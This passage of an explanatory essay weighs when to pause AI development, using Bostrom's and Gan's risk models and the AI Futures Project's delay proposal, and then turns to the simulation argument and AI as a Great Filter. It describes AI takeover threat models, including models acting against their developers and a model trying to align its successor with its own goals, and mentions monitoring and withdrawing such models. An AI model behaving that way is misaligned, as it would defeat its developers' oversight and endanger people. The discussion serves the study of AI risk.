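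Changing his assumptions can make the best launch date later or earlier. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the best wait is eight months. It rises to 2.6 years if people care 3% less about each later year. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best choice is to launch at once.

A more realistic version of the model separates the time before superintelligence is technically possible from any pause before people deploy it. Bostrom expects safety research to move fastest just after such a system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself and use its abilities in their work. He pictures a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, and much slower progress after that. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before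 deploying it. The pause should be longer if the system keeps failing safety tests and shorter if it keeps passing them.

The mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But his results give anyone who cares mainly about people alive today a reason to accept risks that would be reckless if the goal were to reach maturity.

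### What would extra time buy?

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to help develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. The letter did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune (2026) that many signatories didn't want a pause but were concerned about how the technology was advancing. He said the companies wanted the option of slowing down later.

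The AI Futures Project proposes a much longer delay, putting off superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Semafor reports that the plan relies on the United States and China agreeing to a temporary pause in frontier research. At a background risk of 10% per century, the 13 years from 2027 to 2040 would carry a risk of about 1.4%. If *s* is 10% now, the delay would have to lower *s* by 1.2 percentage points to keep the total risk from rising. If *s* is 75%, about a third of a percentage point would be enough.

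Advocates of delay expect far more than that. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that slower progress could give developers a year or two to test models, research how to make AI pursue its developers' goals, and work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The AI Futures Project says that capable but not yet superhuman AI could do much of the safety research itself. Companies would also have time to choose safer but less efficient designs, monitor their systems more closely, and withdraw a model caught trying to align its successor with its own goals instead of the company's.

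In the project's example, risk limits lower the chance of takeover from 75% to about 40%. If this took an extra year, the 35-percentage-point reduction would be more than a thousand times what the delay condition requires. The background risk can therefore be ignored in this example, and the case for delay depends on whether a year of safety work could achieve a reduction anywhere near that large. Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

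Gan's model shows what the project's figures imply. It covers the 18 months in which AI, at full speed, would go from automating software engineering to outperforming the best experts at almost every mental task. During this period, existing models might act against their developers, and each new model might turn out to be uncontrollable. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both dangers.

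The total hazard at full speed is 1.386, which corresponds to the 75% risk. Gan interprets the project's safer scenario as a one-year pause at the start and calculates that each month of safety research must remove 8.3% of all later hazard to lower the risk to 40%. The year's research then cuts the later hazard to 0.493, while existing models add 0.018 during the pause. The total of 0.511 gives a 40% risk. Because Gan chose the productivity of research to produce this result, the model is not independent evidence that a pause would work so well.

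Sources disagree about when a pause would be most useful. The AI Futures Project thinks slowing down late is worth more, because smarter AI can then help with safety, and Bostrom similarly favours a pause once the system exists. In Gan's main scenario, however, a year's pause is best at the beginning, because knowledge gained early protects people from every later model. If computing power moves from improving AI to safety research during the pause, the risk falls from 75% to 15%.

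A later pause does better if advanced models make research much more productive and early findings go out of date. If research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period and half of early knowledge loses its value, the best time to pause is after about nine months. But the risk is then 27%, compared with 30% if the pause starts at once. In this model, pausing at some point matters much more than choosing the best time.

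However, waiting until the last few weeks to pause is a mistake. After about month 16, a pause with safety research at its usual level raises the risk, because a very dangerous model already exists and there is little later danger left to prevent. The delay condition must therefore count the hazard from existing AI as well as the background hazard. If safety research achieved nothing, a pause at any time would only prolong people's exposure to the models they already had.

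### How a pause could raise the risk

A pause by one developer may let a less careful one take the lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the leading country stopped advancing, its closest rival would need about a year to catch up. Suppose a pause would lower *s* from 50% to 40% if the leader stayed ahead, but *s* would be 70% if a rival overtook it. The pause would then reduce the overall risk only if the chance of being overtaken was below one in three.

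Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leader uses up its lead, since this needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks the lead is currently a few months at most. An agreement between rivals could last longer, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that states might accept one out of self-interest if they thought the danger of racing outweighed the likely prize. Such an agreement could also fail, because some countries might cheat or a ban on civilian work might push development into secret military programmes.

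Computer hardware and methods could keep improving during a pause, which would make progress afterwards sudden and more dangerous than steady progress. A pause that came too early might also seem pointless and make people less willing to accept one when it was needed.

Bostrom also worries that a temporary pause could become permanent, which would be especially bad for a civilisation that would take a long time to reach technological maturity without AI. Suppose it would need 100 centuries, at a background risk of 10% per century. If a short pause would lower *s* from 10% to 5%, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of its becoming permanent was below about 5%. If it would lower *s* from 75% to 40%, it would be worthwhile as long as that chance was below 58%.

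## Does being close to maturity count against the view that nearly all civilisations fail?

If nearly all civilisations at our level failed to reach technological maturity, it would be surprising if ours got most of the way there. Bostrom writes in his FAQ that if humanity came close to maturity "with no clear peril in sight", the first possibility, that nearly all fail, would become less likely. The other two possibilities, that mature civilisations don't run simulations of people like us and that we live in a simulation, would then become more likely.

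Bostrom made a similar point in Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), saying that there were fewer chances to "hop off the train" between present technology and ancestor-simulations than in the early 2000s. He thought it reasonable for other people to raise their probability that we live in a simulation, though his own had risen only a little. In a 2025 interview, Young and Profiting's *Nick Bostrom*, he said that even getting halfway rules out some of the places where a universal barrier could be. If humanity gained the ability to run such simulations and still wanted to, only the third possibility would remain.

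In 2024 he said that better virtual reality and AI make it easier to imagine conscious minds in computers. That supports the argument's assumption that such simulations are possible, but it isn't evidence that civilisations survive. The rest of his case is that a shorter wait leaves less time for a civilisation to be destroyed, and that each stage passed leaves fewer places where a barrier could lie.

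### Less time for attrition

If the risk of destruction is 10% per century, attrition alone makes the first possibility true only if civilisations typically need about 240 centuries to mature. Suppose we learned that humanity would mature in three centuries if nothing destroyed it, which would give it a 73% chance of reaching maturity. Attrition could then make the first possibility true only if fewer than about 1 in 72 billion civilisations could mature as quickly as ours, and it would be a remarkable coincidence for ours to be one of them. This argument depends on how much time remains, not on how much progress people have already made.

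### Fewer places for a barrier

Suppose we give a credence of one third to a barrier that stops nearly every civilisation, and think it equally likely to lie at any of ten stages on the way to maturity. If humanity passes five stages, half of the barrier's possible locations are gone. The credence that it lies ahead falls to:

(1/3 × 1/2) / (1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3) = 20%

After nine stages it is about 5%. If we had split the other two thirds equally between the second and third possibilities, each would now have about 48%.

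The result is very different if the barrier probably lies at the end. In the last column of the table, the barrier has a 90% chance of being at the tenth stage, and the remaining 10% is spread evenly over the first nine.

| Stages passed | Credence in a barrier ahead, if all stages are equally likely | Credence in a barrier ahead, if 90% of its probability is at the last stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% |
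| 5 | 20% | 32% |
| 9 | 4.8% | 31% |

Passing the early stages never counts against a barrier at the last one. In the even case, the credence that the barrier lies at the tenth stage rises from 3.3% at the start to 4.8% after nine stages, because passing those stages rules out a barrier at any of them. But the total credence in a barrier somewhere ahead falls.

Bostrom's condition that there be no clear peril in sight therefore matters. A civilisation at the ninth stage can learn more by examining the tenth than by counting the stages it has passed. Suppose its credence in a final barrier is 31%. If research on the last step gives reassuring results that are ten times as likely without a barrier as with one, the credence falls to about 4%. Alarming results that are ten times as likely with a barrier would instead raise it to 82%. Many researchers think advanced AI could destroy humanity,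 which is a clear peril in sight, so Bostrom's remark does not yet fully apply.

One of the two reasons can also hold without the other. A civilisation ten years from maturity might have almost no attrition left to survive but still face the only serious barrier.

### The Great Filter

Astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations, and we might be able to infer from this where such a barrier lies. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) used that name for whatever keeps nearly all dead matter from becoming a civilisation that expands across space. He listed nine steps: a suitable star system, molecules that reproduce, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, multicellular life, animals that use tools and have big brains, our present stage, and expansion into space. Since no civilisation seems to have completed all nine, at least one step must be much harder than it looks.

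The answer depends largely on whether the hard steps are behind us or ahead. If life almost never begins, we would see no other civilisations even if every one that reached our level flourished. If life and intelligence are common, something must stop civilisations later, and it will probably stop ours. Hanson concluded that signs of extraterrestrial life would therefore be bad news. In *Where Are They?* (2008), Bostrom likewise explains why he hopes the search for it finds nothing. Complex life would be worse news than simple life because it would rule out more of the early steps as the hard ones, according to Centauri Dreams' *The ‘Great Filter’ Tackles Fermi* (2008).

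As a rough illustration, suppose the filter is a single step and is equally likely to be any of Hanson's nine. The chance that it lies ahead of us is then one in nine. Finding single-celled life on Mars that had arisen independently would rule out the second and third steps and raise that chance to one in seven. Finding independent multicellular life there would raise it to one in four. The first step would remain in both cases, because Mars orbits the same star as Earth. If the life had travelled from one planet to the other, we would learn much less.

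A filter ahead of us would not automatically make the first possibility true. There are about 10²² stars in view, so the whole filter must be strong enough to stop about that many starts. Hanson suspected that most of it lay in biological evolution. He showed that eleven hard steps, each with a chance of about one in a hundred, would be enough. One of these steps was humanity avoiding both self-destruction and a permanent ban on space settlement. A 1% chance of success would be terrible for us, but if 1% of civilisations matured, nearly everyone could still be living in a simulation.

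Hanson also considered a much harsher future, which he thought possible but unlikely, in which only one in a million worlds at our stage escapes nuclear war or ecological disaster. Even that failure rate would be far too low to bring the simulated share of people down to 1%. If mature civilisations run a billion simulations each, the part of the filter between us and maturity would have to stop all but 1 in 99 billion civilisations, which is about half of the whole filter, counted in powers of ten.

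The silence of the sky is also evidence about expansion, and a civilisation could mature without expanding much. It could run simulations on computers near its own star and never spread far enough for us to notice. Hanson doubted that many would stay at home, because even people absorbed in virtual reality would want more matter and energy for their computers, and a few colonists are enough to start an expansion. But *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that a civilisation with advanced AI and self-running industry might give up grand projects of conquest while still sending out small, quiet probes. If so, there could be many mature civilisations even though the sky looks empty.

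### Advanced AI as a late barrier

A barrier that makes the first possibility true has to affect nearly every civilisation, and advanced AI is a plausible candidate because nearly all of them may try to build it. Bostrom thinks people could in principle reach most of the same capabilities by writing separate software for every task, but that one AI able to learn all the tasks would be far easier to make. AI also comes late, and surviving nuclear weapons or disease is little evidence that a civilisation can control machines more capable than itself. The example with 90% of the probability at the last stage may therefore be the more realistic one.

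Garrett proposes AI as a Great Filter in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024). He compares the rapid progress of AI with the slow development of protective measures, especially the ability to live on more than one planet. On this view, AI destroys or destabilises civilisations while they still live on only one planet.

We cannot tell from the size of the danger to humanity whether AI is a near-universal barrier. Somebody who puts the risk at 75% may think there is a 75% chance that controlling advanced AI is practically impossible for any civilisation, or they may think that three in four civilisations fail. Only the first view implies 75% credence in a near-universal barrier at the last stage.

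A well-known objection to blaming the silent sky on AI is that a hostile AI that destroyed its makers and then gathered resources from other stars would be as visible as any other expanding civilisation. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI"), a forum post, develops this from a remark by Hanson and argues that the more confident we are that the filter lies ahead, the less we should think it consists of hostile AI. Kenzi Amodei, whose views appear in *Superintelligence 27*, further concluded that we should worry more about dangers that arrive before AI.

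Several readers of the post disagreed. One suggested that an AI might expand at nearly the speed of light. At 99.9% of that speed, it would cross a galaxy 100,000 light years wide and arrive only about a century after the first light from its departure, so its victims would have little warning. This could explain why we might not see an expanding AI in advance, but not why none has reached Earth. Many stars are billions of years older than the Sun, so if such expansions were common, one would probably have arrived long before humans evolved.

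A better reply is that an AI might not expand. It might only stimulate its own reward signal, or it could wipe out life on its planet and then break down. The objection makes expanding AI an unlikely explanation of the silent sky, but it doesn't rule out AI that destroys its makers and stays where it is. It also doesn't show that AI is safe for humanity, because if the hard steps are all behind us, there may be no other civilisations whose AI we could have seen.

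### Does a takeover by AI count as failure?

If AI kills everyone and then reaches maturity, whether that counts as a failure depends on which of Bostrom's wordings of the first possibility is used. In the FAQ, the human species goes extinct before the posthuman stage, and *The Simulation Argument* also refers to whether a species avoids extinction. An AI takeover that kills everybody is a failure on both of these wordings. But f_P is a fraction of civilisations, and it is less clear that a civilisation has ended when machines it built are still developing its technology.

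The simulation argument works only if such a takeover counts as success. Suppose that in every civilisation, AI destroys the species that built it and then reaches maturity. If we count these civilisations as failures, f_P is zero, and the formula implies that nobody lives in a simulation. Yet if one in every million of these AIs ran a billion ancestor-simulations, simulated people would outnumber unsimulated people by a thousand to one. The first possibility would be true as Bostrom words it, but it would give us no reason to doubt that we were simulated.

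It is more useful to ask whether any descendant of a civilisation, biological or not, becomes able to run simulations. This fits Bostrom's picture of posthumans, since he told Young and Profiting that people who moved their minds into computers and kept enhancing them might become hard to distinguish from AI. It also separates f_P from the question of whether the future is good. In the 2024 interview, he said that the concept of existential risk has a value component, which is especially prominent with AI because something would still exist after a takeover and people would have to judge its worth. The formula doesn't require that judgement because it uses only the number of simulations.

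On this definition, the danger of AI mostly affects the second possibility rather than the first, because the question becomes whether an AI that had replaced its makers would want to simulate them. It might want to even if it didn't care about them. Bostrom suggests that posthumans could simulate the origins of many civilisations to learn what kinds of superintelligence they might meet in space, and an AI could have the same reason.

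Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, roughly estimates a 60% chance that large simulations with conscious inhabitants will become feasible, provided that nothing halts technological progress in the next century. If they become feasible, he puts the chance that nobody runs them in large numbers at about 25%. About 15 percentage points of that are for people losing control to AI systems that choose not to run them. These are one philosopher's judgements about humanity's future, and they cover many kinds of simulation besides ancestor-simulations. For the second possibility to be true, almost every AI in the universe would have to make the same choice.

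AI could still make f_P tiny if it usually destroyed its makers and then failed to mature. Dougan (2026), in *The Great Filter hypothesis*, describes something similar, although his main filter is falling population. He argues that a species has fewer children as it gains medicine and contraception, and that machines increasingly replace the missing people. He suggests that the machines never become conscious, and that they stop working once the species is extinct.

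It isn't clear why machines would need consciousness to keep going. A machine that could repair itself, find energy and build copies of itself might continue without it. And if no machine could be conscious, the simulation argument would fail for a simpler reason, since simulated people would have no experiences.

### What one civilisation can tell us about others

The first possibility is about all civilisations, and we have seen only one. But a single civilisation passing a certain stage is strong evidence against a barrier there that stops almost all of them. If half of civilisations pass the stage, humanity's passing it is about 50 billion times as likely as if only 1 in 99 billion does. The same observation can hardly distinguish a pass rate of 10% from one of 90%, because humanity's passing is only nine times as likely at the higher rate. This uncertainty doesn't matter much to the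 simulation argument, because either rate would allow an enormous number of simulations.

The anthropic shadow is a problem here too. If there are enough civilisations, a few will pass even a barrier that stops all but 1 in 99 billion, and only those few can look back on having passed it. On the strictest version of the objection, the fact that we have passed nine stages is no evidence that they were easy.

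Yet accepting the objection hardly changes the credence in a barrier ahead. In the even version of the ten-stage example, accepting it leaves a 30% credence in a barrier at one of the nine stages already passed and 3.3% in a barrier at the tenth, compared with 4.8% at the tenth under ordinary updating. In the version with a probable late barrier, the credence in a barrier ahead is 30% if the objection is accepted and 31% under ordinary updating.

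A barrier behind us would not make it less likely that we live in a simulation, because it would reduce the number of unsimulated civilisations at our level and the number that mature by the same factor. Suppose only 1 in 99 billion civilisations passes the fifth stage, but all of those mature and run a billion ancestor-simulations each. Among people who have reached the ninth stage, the simulated would still outnumber the unsimulated by a billion to one. When we ask whether we are simulated, f_P must therefore measure survival from our present stage onwards.

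Selection does limit what survivors can learn from how easily they got here. Hanson gives the example of someone who has an hour to open five locks by trial and error. The three hardest locks would take 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. In the rare cases where the person opens all five in time, those three take about 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours, so the hardest lock seems no harder than the one that normally takes a tenth as long. Similarly, a civilisation that got through a dangerous period quickly can't infer from the speed alone that the period was safe, or that a similar one ahead will be.

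A different form of anthropic reasoning makes a late filter, one still ahead of us, more likely. *Superintelligence 27* describes the idea that we should favour hypotheses on which more people end up in our situation. Suppose an early filter would leave one civilisation at our level in the visible universe, while a late filter would leave a million. If the two seemed equally likely at first, this reasoning would make the late filter a million times as likely as the early one.

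But this reasoning supports the third possibility even more. If the one civilisation that passed the early filter went on to run a billion ancestor-simulations, there would be a billion histories containing people in our apparent situation, a thousand times as many as under the late filter. Anyone who weighs hypotheses by their number of observers should therefore prefer the third possibility. Saad adds that the apparent absence of other civilisations, taken at face value, counts against weighing hypotheses this way, because doing so also leads us to expect a universe full of civilisations.

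### If the evidence comes from inside a simulation

All this evidence is about the world as it appears to us, and simulators could have chosen what we see. Our apparent progress might then be no evidence of how real civilisations develop. The same applies to the lack of visible alien civilisations. Saad notes that we might see none because we live in a simulated universe smaller than it looks.

Bostrom answers a more general version of this worry by considering both cases. If we live in a simulation, the third possibility is true, and the underlying reality contains at least one simulation. If we don't, our evidence about physics and technology is what it seems to be, and the original argument applies. Either way, at least one of the three possibilities holds.

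If we divide the cases in the same way, our closeness to maturity keeps most of its weight as evidence. If we are outside a simulation, our progress is real and counts against a barrier in the usual way. If we are inside one, at least one civilisation has matured. That alone doesn't prove that f_P is large, since the simulators might be the only survivors among trillions of civilisations, but the failure rate among those civilisations is no longer a reason to think that we are unsimulated.

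Bostrom's answer does not show that being close to maturity favours the second and third possibilities equally, because that depends on how often simulated people get this far. A complete ancestor-simulation repeats the history of a civilisation that matured, so its inhabitants pass through every stage. But Bostrom also says that simulators might end a simulated civilisation soon after it starts using too much computing power, for example by running simulations of its own.

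Suppose we started with a credence of one third in each possibility, the barrier was equally likely to be at each of the ten stages, and simulators stopped nine out of ten simulations before the ninth stage was complete. After we completed nine stages, our credence would be about 8% in the first possibility, 83% in the second and 8% in the third. Getting close to maturity would then count against living in a simulation as well as against a barrier.
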